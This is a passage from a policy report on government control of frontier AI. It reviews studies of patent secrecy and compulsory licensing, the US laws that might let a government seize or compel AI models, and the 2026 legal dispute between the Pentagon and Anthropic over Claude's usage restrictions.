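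Leaks and thefts offer a better sample, because the person taking the files does not wait for the secrets to lose their value. The documents that Edward Snowden took in 2013 suggested that the NSA usually got around good encryption by stealing keys, hacking devices or weakening products, and gave little sign that it could break the strongest public ciphers directly. The hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published did suggest a lead, because the NSA had reportedly used one of the software flaws behind them for more than five years without anyone else fixing it.

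Flame, a spying program that security companies discovered on computers in the Middle East in 2012, suggests a partial state lead. Its makers, almost certainly working for a state, had forged a Microsoft certificate with a variation on an attack that academics had published a few years earlier. The academics recognised the general method but had not seen that version.

By the 2010s, governments seem to have had only a small lead in the mathematics of encryption and a larger one in knowing about particular software flaws. Commercial AI models now threaten the larger lead.

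## What secrecy and compulsory sharing do to later invention

A government that takes control of a private invention can bar almost everyone else from using or studying it, or it can let other companies use it even if the owner objects. Opponents of state control say that taking a technology is self-defeating because less invention follows. Economists have tested this claim in several episodes by comparing inventions that a government or company closed off, or that a government opened up, with similar ones that were left alone.

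Most of these studies count patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents closely related to it, so if many patents cite an invention, many later inventions have probably built on it. The measure is rough because patent examiners choose many of the citations and because the count leaves out improvements that companies keep secret.

### Patents sealed in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, and delayed their patents. The orders covered about one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

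Officials had chosen important inventions to seal, so the sealed patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Because this selection would make secrecy appear to help invention in a simple comparison, Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. An order on an application filed in 1940 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order on one filed in 1945 caused almost no delay. For each filing year, he measured the gap between sealed patents and others in the same field, then checked whether it was worse for patents filed earlier.

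Gross traced 8,475 of the orders, and 6,353 of those applications had become patents by 1979. Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, longer secrecy reduced later use. Relative to other patents of the same age and field, a sealed patent from 1945 was about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than one from 1940, which had been secret for longer. He found no effect for the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to describe their inventions to military suppliers, and none when he combined the two groups. The shortfall was in citations from patents filed three or four years after the sealed ones, and it then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later use of the ideas but not prevented it altogether.

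Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Gross estimates that small companies whose wartime applications in a field were all kept secret were 67 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war than small companies with almost none kept secret. The difference was still 40 points in the late 1950s. There was no clear effect on large companies. Secrecy also reduced sales, at least for a while. Chemical terms that first appeared in sealed patents were almost entirely missing from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, but not from its 1949 catalogue.

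The main weakness is that patents cannot show whether a company stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks companies did less research, because large companies, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, changed least. The Patent Office also began printing citations only in 1947, so he could not count earlier ones.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of sealed patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the orders were ending.

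### Secrecy orders in peacetime

In 1951, Congress permanently authorized the government to order inventions kept secret. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Other inventors could not cite a patent while it was secret, so the researchers measured the effect of secrecy during that time by looking at the older, public patents that each secret patent had cited. If the secret invention had been public, other inventors might have built on it and cited the same older work.

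They matched these older patents with others that an ordinary patent had cited. The matched patents came from the same field and year and had the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. They kept only orders that lasted at least three years, which left 505 patents that a secret patent had cited and 1,244 that none had.

During the secrecy period, the patents with a secret descendant each received about 1.35 fewer citations than the comparison group. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 40%, relative to the average across both groups. The fall is about 36% relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, and 29% under a different statistical model. The gap remained five years after the secret patents appeared.

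Two further results suggest that secrecy caused the fall. Orders lasting less than a year had no measurable effect. The Patent Office did not publish applications before granting them, so a short order hid nothing extra. The loss was also concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Nearby engineers can pick up ideas in other ways, but distant ones depend more on written descriptions.

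The matching is a weakness because two patents with the same early citations may have had different prospects, and officials did not choose inventions for secrecy at random. Some of the missing later inventions may also exist under secrecy orders. Such hidden inventions cannot easily explain the whole fall in citations, since citations also fell, though by less, in fields that received no secrecy orders.

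### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Celera, the company that raced the public Human Genome Project, restricted access to some of its results without any government order. When it sequenced a gene first, it controlled that gene for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the gene again and released the result. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared about 1,700 of these genes with genes that had always been public.

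Celera's genes led to 20 to 30% less later research and product development, and the gap persisted after Celera's control ended. Scientists had a head start on the genes they could study freely in 2001, and they probably preferred to keep working on genes they already knew something about.

The public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, leaving Celera with genes that would have attracted less interest anyway. Williams partly dealt with this by following the same genes before and after they became public. Her estimate also leaves out any benefit from Celera's entry, which probably sped up the sequencing of the whole genome.

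### German patents licensed to American companies

The United States seized German-owned patents during the First World War under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and American companies could then get licences to use them. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare chemical fields where American companies received these licences with fields where they did not. Licensing increased American invention by 20%.

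Companies may have asked for licences in fields where they already expected to grow, which would make the estimate too high. The war had also cut off imports of German dyes and drugs, which gave Americans a reason to learn to make them with or without the patents. The patents did not contain everything a manufacturer needed to know. In the early 1920s Du Pont recruited chemists from the German company Bayer to help it make dyes.

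Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany, although the seizure could have discouraged German companies from inventing. They think the true effect could be larger, because wartime demand had put the licensed fields at a disadvantage. New American competitors may have pushed German companies to improve. But the German companies had lost only their American rights and could reasonably have seen the seizure as a consequence of a war that was over, whereas a company that expects a government to take each new invention has much less reason to produce one.

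### Bell's patents after 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs and lobbied to keep the company whole. Under the settlement of January 1956, Bell stayed intact but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents, 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free of charge. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

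Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of Bell's patents with 70,180 from other owners that had the same field, year and number of early citations. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, citations of Bell's patents by other companies were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. Citations by young, small companies and individual inventors increased by 32%, and those by everybody else by 6%.

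Electronics was growing quickly in the 1950s, so inventors might have used Bell's patents more even without the settlement. To test this, Watzinger and colleagues looked at four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, that already had patent agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the settlement. These companies did not cite Bell's patents more often afterward.

Almost none of the extra invention was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A rival could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but Bell's operating companies bought equipment from Bell's factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In other industries Bell had only supplied technology, so a newcomer with a licence could find customers.

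Bell did not cut its research much. It built on its own patents less, but this offset only about 30% of the gain from other companies. But Bell is a poor guide to how most companies would react, because regulators let it earn a return on its costs and it could charge reasonable royalties on any patent issued after the settlement.

### Why access matters more than ownership

The results fit together better when sorted by whether other people could build on an invention than by who owned it.

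| Inventions | Owner afterwards | Could others build on them? | Later invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed patents, 1940–45 | The inventor | Not until the order ended, with exceptions for contractors | Lower after long secrecy, except for contractors |
| Sealed patents, 1982–2000 | The inventor | Not until the order ended | About 30 to 40% lower |
| Celera's genes | Celera, for up to two years | Only on Celera's terms | 20 to 30% lower |
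| German chemical patents | American authorities and their licensees | Yes, with a licence | 20% higher in the United States |
| Bell's patents outside telecommunications | Bell | Yes, free | Higher |
| Bell's patents in telecommunications | Bell | Legally yes, but with few customers | Little change |

Later invention fell under secrecy orders but rose in Bell's case, although the inventors kept their inventions and Bell kept its patents. It also rose after German companies lost their American patents outright. Watzinger and colleagues cite research by Bhaven Sampat and Williams that found gene patents had no effect on later research. A gene patent gives its owner legal rights but publishes the sequence, while Celera limited access to the sequence itself.

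This pattern supports a narrower version of the warning that state control slows invention. Restricting access to a technology usually slows the work that builds on it, and sharing it usually speeds that work up, at least where newcomers can sell what they make. But the studies cover what happens to existing inventions, and none of these governments took over a working laboratory and ran it. The studies therefore don't address Thierer's main concern, which is whether officials would choose good projects for the next invention.

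### How far the results apply to AI

Unlike a patent, which describes how to make an invention, model weights don't show how a company trained the model. A government that seized the weights and gave them to other companies would therefore help those companies make products more than train better models. The cloud companies that own most AI chips also sell AI services, so a start-up with free weights could be in a similar position to a telephone maker with free Bell patents.

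Secrecy about training methods is closer to the patent cases, because a researcher who reads about a method can improve on it. But frontier labs already keep many of their methods secret from one another, so a government order to keep those methods secret would hinder later inventors less than an order to withhold something the company was about to publish.

Delay also hurts AI companies more. Until 1995 an American patent lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so an inventor whose application spent three years under secrecy still got the full term, but an AI company doesn't get lost time back. If a model stays competitive for six months, the 30 days of government access allowed by Executive Order 14409 could use up a sixth of its useful life. The finding that secrecy orders of less than a year did no harm is weak evidence that short delays are harmless for AI, because the public would not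 have seen those patents any sooner without the order, whereas a finished AI model could be on sale within weeks.

The pace of AI also limits the damage from withholding any one model. Developers who cannot get it can build on a competitor's model or wait a few months for another company to catch up. Officials would have to keep restricting all the leading models to cause a loss of later work like the one Gross found.

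Officials may want to slow later work on some capabilities. If a model can find serious software flaws, they could see a 40% fall in the number of people building on that ability as a success. The wartime orders suggest that secrecy can achieve this, but they applied to one invention at a time, so the Patent Office could keep a radar circuit secret and still allow a patent on a washing machine. A frontier model's hacking skills come with its skills in medicine and programming, so withholding the whole model delays useful work as well as dangerous work.

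The wartime contractors are an encouraging precedent for giving restricted models to trusted partners. Their sealed inventions could still reach selected suppliers, and Gross found no loss of later citations. But they had a government customer, which a hospital or a small software company using a restricted model may not have. In the wartime results, the companies that suffered were small ones and those without government contracts. Large AI labs could similarly benefit from rules that kept smaller competitors away from the best models.

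As with encryption, secrecy at home does little to delay a foreign rival that can make the same discovery. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, reported that its contractors feared foreign companies would reach world markets first while American inventions stayed secret. The problem is greater for AI than for most inventions kept secret in the 1940s, because some Chinese developers release their models' weights.

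Compulsory sharing carries a different risk. AI labs have no regulator guaranteeing them a return, so investors who fund new models in the hope of selling access to them might stop if they expected the government to give the models away. The Bell settlement limited this danger by making only existing patents free. A similar rule for AI could require labs to release the weights of models more than a year old. This would cost the labs fairly little, but it would probably also add little to what developers can already get from free Chinese models.

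## What American law lets the government take

A president who wanted to take a company's AI model would have to rely on older statutes designed for steel mills, tank factories and patent applications, because no law has been written for that purpose.

| Power | What the government gets | What must happen first | Is the owner paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders (Defense Production Act) | Existing goods or services ahead of other customers | The president considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence | Yes, the usual price |
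| Allocation (same Act) | Compulsory contracts, and a say in who receives materials, services and facilities | The same, with extra findings for controls on a civilian market | For what it supplies, but not necessarily for lost sales |
| Information demands (same Act) | Reports, records and inspections | Officials need the information to administer the Act | No |
| Secrecy orders (Invention Secrecy Act) | Silence about an invention | An agency thinks publication would harm national security | Only if the owner proves a loss |
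| Government patent use | Use of a patented invention without permission | Nothing | Yes, afterwards |
| Plant seizure (Selective Service Act of 1948) | Control of a plant | The owner refuses an order for articles Congress has authorised solely for the armed forces or nuclear programme | Yes |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in the first months of the Korean War. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the Act therefore relies on a power that the law no longer grants.

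The government mostly uses the Defense Production Act for priority orders. Such an order would make a lab short of computing power serve the Pentagon first. The Act protects a company from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers the power to issue these orders well established, including for software.

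Allocation goes much further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. But officials have used allocation so rarely since the 1950s that its limits are largely untested. It would probably suit AI chips better than AI models, because chips are scarce physical goods like aluminium and copper.

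Neither power requires a war or a declared emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act requires these findings for controls on a material's general distribution, so a single order for one agency may not need them.

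The Act also defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy, space, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure as well as weapons. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critical essay for the Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have kept expanding the term. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the Act to raise petrol and diesel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). That plan used the Act's funding for industry, which is much less coercive than a compulsory order.

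The Act's information powers let the government demand reports and records and inspect a company's premises. President Biden used them in a 2023 order to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to describe the training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. They did not have to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the precedent still makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

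Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has renewed it for only months at a time. Those parts lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December the annual defence bill extended them to 30 September 2026. The next extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026, and Trump signed it on 2 September.

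During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies can arguably still place new priority orders under contracts that already carried a rating, so a lab with such a contract might still have to accept them. The protection from damages does not expire.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and limit compulsory orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually have dozens in force, so the main effect of the limit might be to make a president name the emergency in public before ordering a lab to do anything.

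### Whether the Act can compel a different model

In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) relayed a report that Hegseth wanted to force the company to tailor its model to the military's needs. Within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, according to Lawfare, so no court ruled on this use of the Act.

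Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that Hegseth could have been demanding that Anthropic either provide its existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses or retrain the model so that it no longer refused.

If the Pentagon wanted only different contract terms, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product, since the model's weights and abilities would not change. It could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its usage rules are part of the service, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise. Neither side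 is certain to win, but Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

Retraining looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies have long held that the Act lets the government force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disagrees. He argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The Supreme Court has become suspicious of presidents who find enormous powers in vague statutes, and recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs for that reason. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

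Anthropic's side of this argument is harder to defend now that it offers Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. Labs have also given less restricted versions of their models to government testers. A lab that already supplies such a model to selected users will have more trouble claiming that it does not make that kind of product. The government would still have to show that the version it wanted was close to one the lab had supplied.

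The closest court cases arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their orders. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis because Congress wrote it to compel production, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it had designed its product to prevent.

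### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who discloses the invention can face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

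About 6,500 secrecy orders are in force. The latest full table in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which uses Patent Office figures, shows 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent lawyer Hansen (2026), gave a figure of 6,543 in February. Officials imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force requested most of them.

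Most of these orders cover inventions that a company developed with the government or under a government contract. Few fall on inventors working without government support. There were none of that kind in fiscal 2024, and Hansen counts 18 in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they block speech before it happens.

An inventor can claim compensation for the harm an order causes, first from the agency and then in court. Hansen warns that this harm can be difficult to prove, because an invention that has never reached the market has no sales to use as evidence. The owner of a secret but promising device may therefore get very little.

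The Invention Secrecy Act does not cover most of what a frontier lab would want to protect. Unlike the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, it applies only after someone files a patent application. Labs patent some techniques, but they keep model weights and many training methods as trade secrets, which the law protects for as long as the company keeps them confidential. A patent application also has to explain how the invention works, so a company with a valuable secret has a good commercial reason not to file one.

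If a lab did apply for a patent on a new training method, a secrecy order could stop it from publishing the method but would not require it to hand over a model trained with it. Export controls would be more useful to a government worried about disclosure, because they can cover technology that nobody has tried to patent.

### Using a patent first and paying later

The US government can use any invention covered by an American patent without declaring an emergency, negotiating first, or even telling the owner. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the owner cannot get a court order to stop the use, and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The same rule protects a contractor who uses the invention for the government with its consent. Pollen and Isherwood sued under an earlier version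 of this law.

Courts often set the payment by estimating the royalty that a willing owner and user would have agreed on. Suppose the Navy bought $100 million of equipment that used a patented part, and similar licences cost 3% of the price. The owner might receive about $3 million, plus compensation for the delay in payment, but could not refuse permission in order to get a higher price.

That loss of bargaining power can matter even if the government never uses the patent. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, considered buying generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then agreed to cut the government's price from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents.

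Section 1498's main weakness for AI is that it lets the government copy without permission but does not make an owner reveal anything. The government can take a published patent to another manufacturer, but it cannot reconstruct a model's weights from a patent, and the section does not cover trade secrets. A companion rule covers copyright, so officials who already had a lab's software could run it and pay later, but they would have to obtain it some other way.

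### The steel seizure of 1952

A president might claim that his duty to protect the country lets him take a model even if no statute does. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 1952. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike was hours away and he feared the army in Korea would run short of weapons. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

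Truman could have tried existing statutes. The DPA still contained its requisition power, but the government considered the procedure too slow for the crisis. The Selective Service Act allowed him to seize a plant whose owner refused to fill a military order. In 1947, however, Congress had considered and rejected a general presidential power to seize plants in labour disputes.

Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. A lab could cite the expiry of the DPA's requisition power to argue that Congress had deliberately withheld the power to take its property. The government could reply that nobody in 1953 was thinking about software, so Congress had been silent about taking AI rather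 than opposed to it.

Most of the justices in *Youngstown* accepted that Congress could have authorised the seizure, so the case does not make nationalisation unconstitutional. If Congress ordered the government to buy out a frontier lab, *Youngstown* would be of little help to the lab, and the dispute would instead be about the price.

### Payment for property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Officials still need authority from Congress to take property, because the amendment does not grant it. Compensation is normally the property's market value at the time of the taking. Courts measure what the owner lost, which can be much less than what the government gained.

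The Supreme Court treated trade secrets, which are intangible like a model's weights, as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and disclose some of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets.

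The Court's answer depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law let companies mark their data as trade secrets and guaranteed protection. Using or disclosing those data against that promise could be a taking, and Monsanto could seek payment.
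- After September 1978 the law told companies in advance how the agency would use their data. Monsanto could accept those terms or not sell the pesticide in the United States, so there was no taking.

A lab that shared an unreleased model for the voluntary tests of 2026 under a written promise of confidentiality would have a fairly strong claim if officials later used the model for something else. The claim would be weaker if the lab had shared it informally to stay on good terms with the White House.

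Congress could also try to follow the post-1978 pesticide rules and make access to the weights a condition of releasing a powerful model. A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), makes it hard to say whether the government would then have to pay. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. It argued that growers could avoid this by selling their grapes for other uses. The Court found a taking and said that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for a share of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about permission to sell dangerous chemicals. A lab would argue that its chatbot is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that the model's hacking skills make it dangerous, like a pesticide.

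### Free speech and forced retraining

A lab might also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. It could argue that it chooses what its model will say and refuse to say, much as an editor chooses what to print. On that view, an order to retrain the model to help with mass surveillance would force the lab to express something it rejects.

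In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. As Rozenshtein notes, several justices doubted how far this protection extends when an algorithm makes the choices. No court has settled whether training an AI model is protected expression.

The government would argue it was ordering equipment. A targeting program that identifies lorries in satellite images expresses very little, and no soldier using a retrained model on a classified network would mistake its answers for the company's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress cut universities' funding if their law schools kept out military recruiters, partly because nobody would assume the schools agreed with everything the recruiters said. The lab's case seems stronger for a general chatbot trained to discuss ethics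 and politics than for a narrow military tool.

The speech argument is also strongest where the government needs the company's staff to do the work. If officials had the weights, they could retrain the model themselves without making the company write anything. A lab that expected to rely on free speech would therefore have to fight hardest against a demand for a copy of the weights.

### A peacetime demand for the weights

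Suppose that in 2027 the DPA has been renewed on its present terms and there is no war or relevant emergency. The defence secretary orders a lab to deliver a copy of its newest model's weights, and the lab refuses. The lab sells access to the model but has never sold the weights, has filed no patents on the model, and has no military contract.

A priority order would probably get the Pentagon only faster access to the service. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The lab's model weights fit that description well, though its case for refusing would be much weaker if it had installed copies on a customer's own computers.

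The government's lawyers would therefore rely on the allocation power. The Act defines "materials" to include products and some technical information, and a set of weights could be either. The lab would answer that directing where goods go is different from acquiring a permanent copy of a company's most valuable asset. Its best argument is probably that Congress originally put requisitioning in a separate title and later let that title expire, so allocation should not be read to include it.

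Officials might instead describe the weights as information. That argument would be more convincing if they wanted to test the model for dangerous abilities, since they could inspect it at the lab and leave the weights there. It would be a weak justification for an intelligence agency to keep a copy and use it every day.

The plant-seizure power in the Selective Service Act is a more serious threat than its age suggests, because it does not require a war. But the government would have to show that weights are "articles or materials" and that Congress had authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. The lab could argue that a general model with hundreds of millions of civilian users does not fit that description. A version built for the Pentagon would fit more easily.

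Wilfully refusing a valid order under the DPA is a crime, so the lab would be unwise to ignore the demand. Rozenshtein cites the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's view that a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Model weights are harder to return than a seized steel mill because a judge cannot be sure that an agency has deleted every copy, so the lab would want a ruling before it delivered anything.

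In *Monsanto* the Court held that an owner generally cannot block a taking that the law authorises if it can sue for payment afterwards. To keep the weights, the lab would therefore have to show that the order was unlawful, as the steel companies did. If it argued only that the government was taking its property, it might be compensated but still have to hand over the model.

Under current statutes, the lab would probably have the better case against handing over a permanent copy. It could still lose, because judges tend to defer to presidents on national security and the allocation power is broad. If it lost, or if Congress passed a new law, it could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.

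The government might argue that it owed very little, because the lab still had its model and could keep selling it. The lab would reply that it had lost the right to decide who holds a copy, which the Court in *Monsanto* considered central to the value of a trade secret. Even if the lab won that point, the award would depend on the model's value rather than its training cost. A model that cost $2 billion to train might be worth much more, or almost nothing if a better one had just come out.

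The lab's loss would depend heavily on what the government did with its copy. Suppose the lab expected $3 billion in future profit from the model, including $200 million from selling access to federal agencies. If the agencies kept the copy to themselves, the lab might lose about $200 million. If they also passed it to contractors who competed with the lab, and the lab's other profits fell from $2.8 billion to $1.8 billion, the lab would lose $1.2 billion.

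The lab would ask for more than lost access fees, arguing that no sensible company would sell its weights for that price, because a buyer could retrain the model and spies might steal the copy. No open market in frontier weights exists to prove this, so experts would have to argue from private deals, such as Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models. The lab might also struggle to find out what the agencies had done with its model, as Pollen struggled to with his gunnery computer.

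*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) would help the lab claim wider business losses. The army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and the Court held that the owner deserved payment for the customers it lost as well as for the use of the building. But the laundry had to stop serving the public, while the lab would still be in business, so the lab would have to show which customers left because of the taking and which moved to a better model.

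## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was over two restrictions in their contract for Anthropic's Claude model. The Pentagon already had Claude on its classified systems and wanted to use it without those restrictions. Within a month, one federal court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon. No court has decided whether the Pentagon can make the broader demand for a lab's model weights.

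### Claude on classified systems

Judge Rita Lin heard one of the cases in San Francisco. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the background, most of which the two sides agreed on. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks.

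The terms were looser for military users than for the public. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these two limits, because once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not read users' questions, alter the model or shut it down.

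### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI hub. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up all but two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

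Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but removing the objection to surveillance would probably also require new laws, so a promise to obey existing law could not settle it.

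The Pentagon later cited two episodes as reasons for distrust. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Later, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei then told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record contains no sign that the company tried to stop it. Still, an officer planning an operation might reasonably not want a supplier to raise such questions during it.

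### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

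Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department made military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it requested. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

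Several agencies immediately began removing Claude, but Michael and Amodei kept exchanging contract drafts. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude suppliers whose products might carry hidden dangers. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It filed in separate courts because one of the laws, from 2018, sends such cases directly to the appeals court in Washington.

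| | Section 3252 (passed in 2010) | Section 4713 (passed in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Do similar things to an information technology product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
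| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Effect | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier arguing openly about a contract was not an adversary. Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers later stopped relying on that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, a loss of trust that Michael had linked partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

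Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found that they had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

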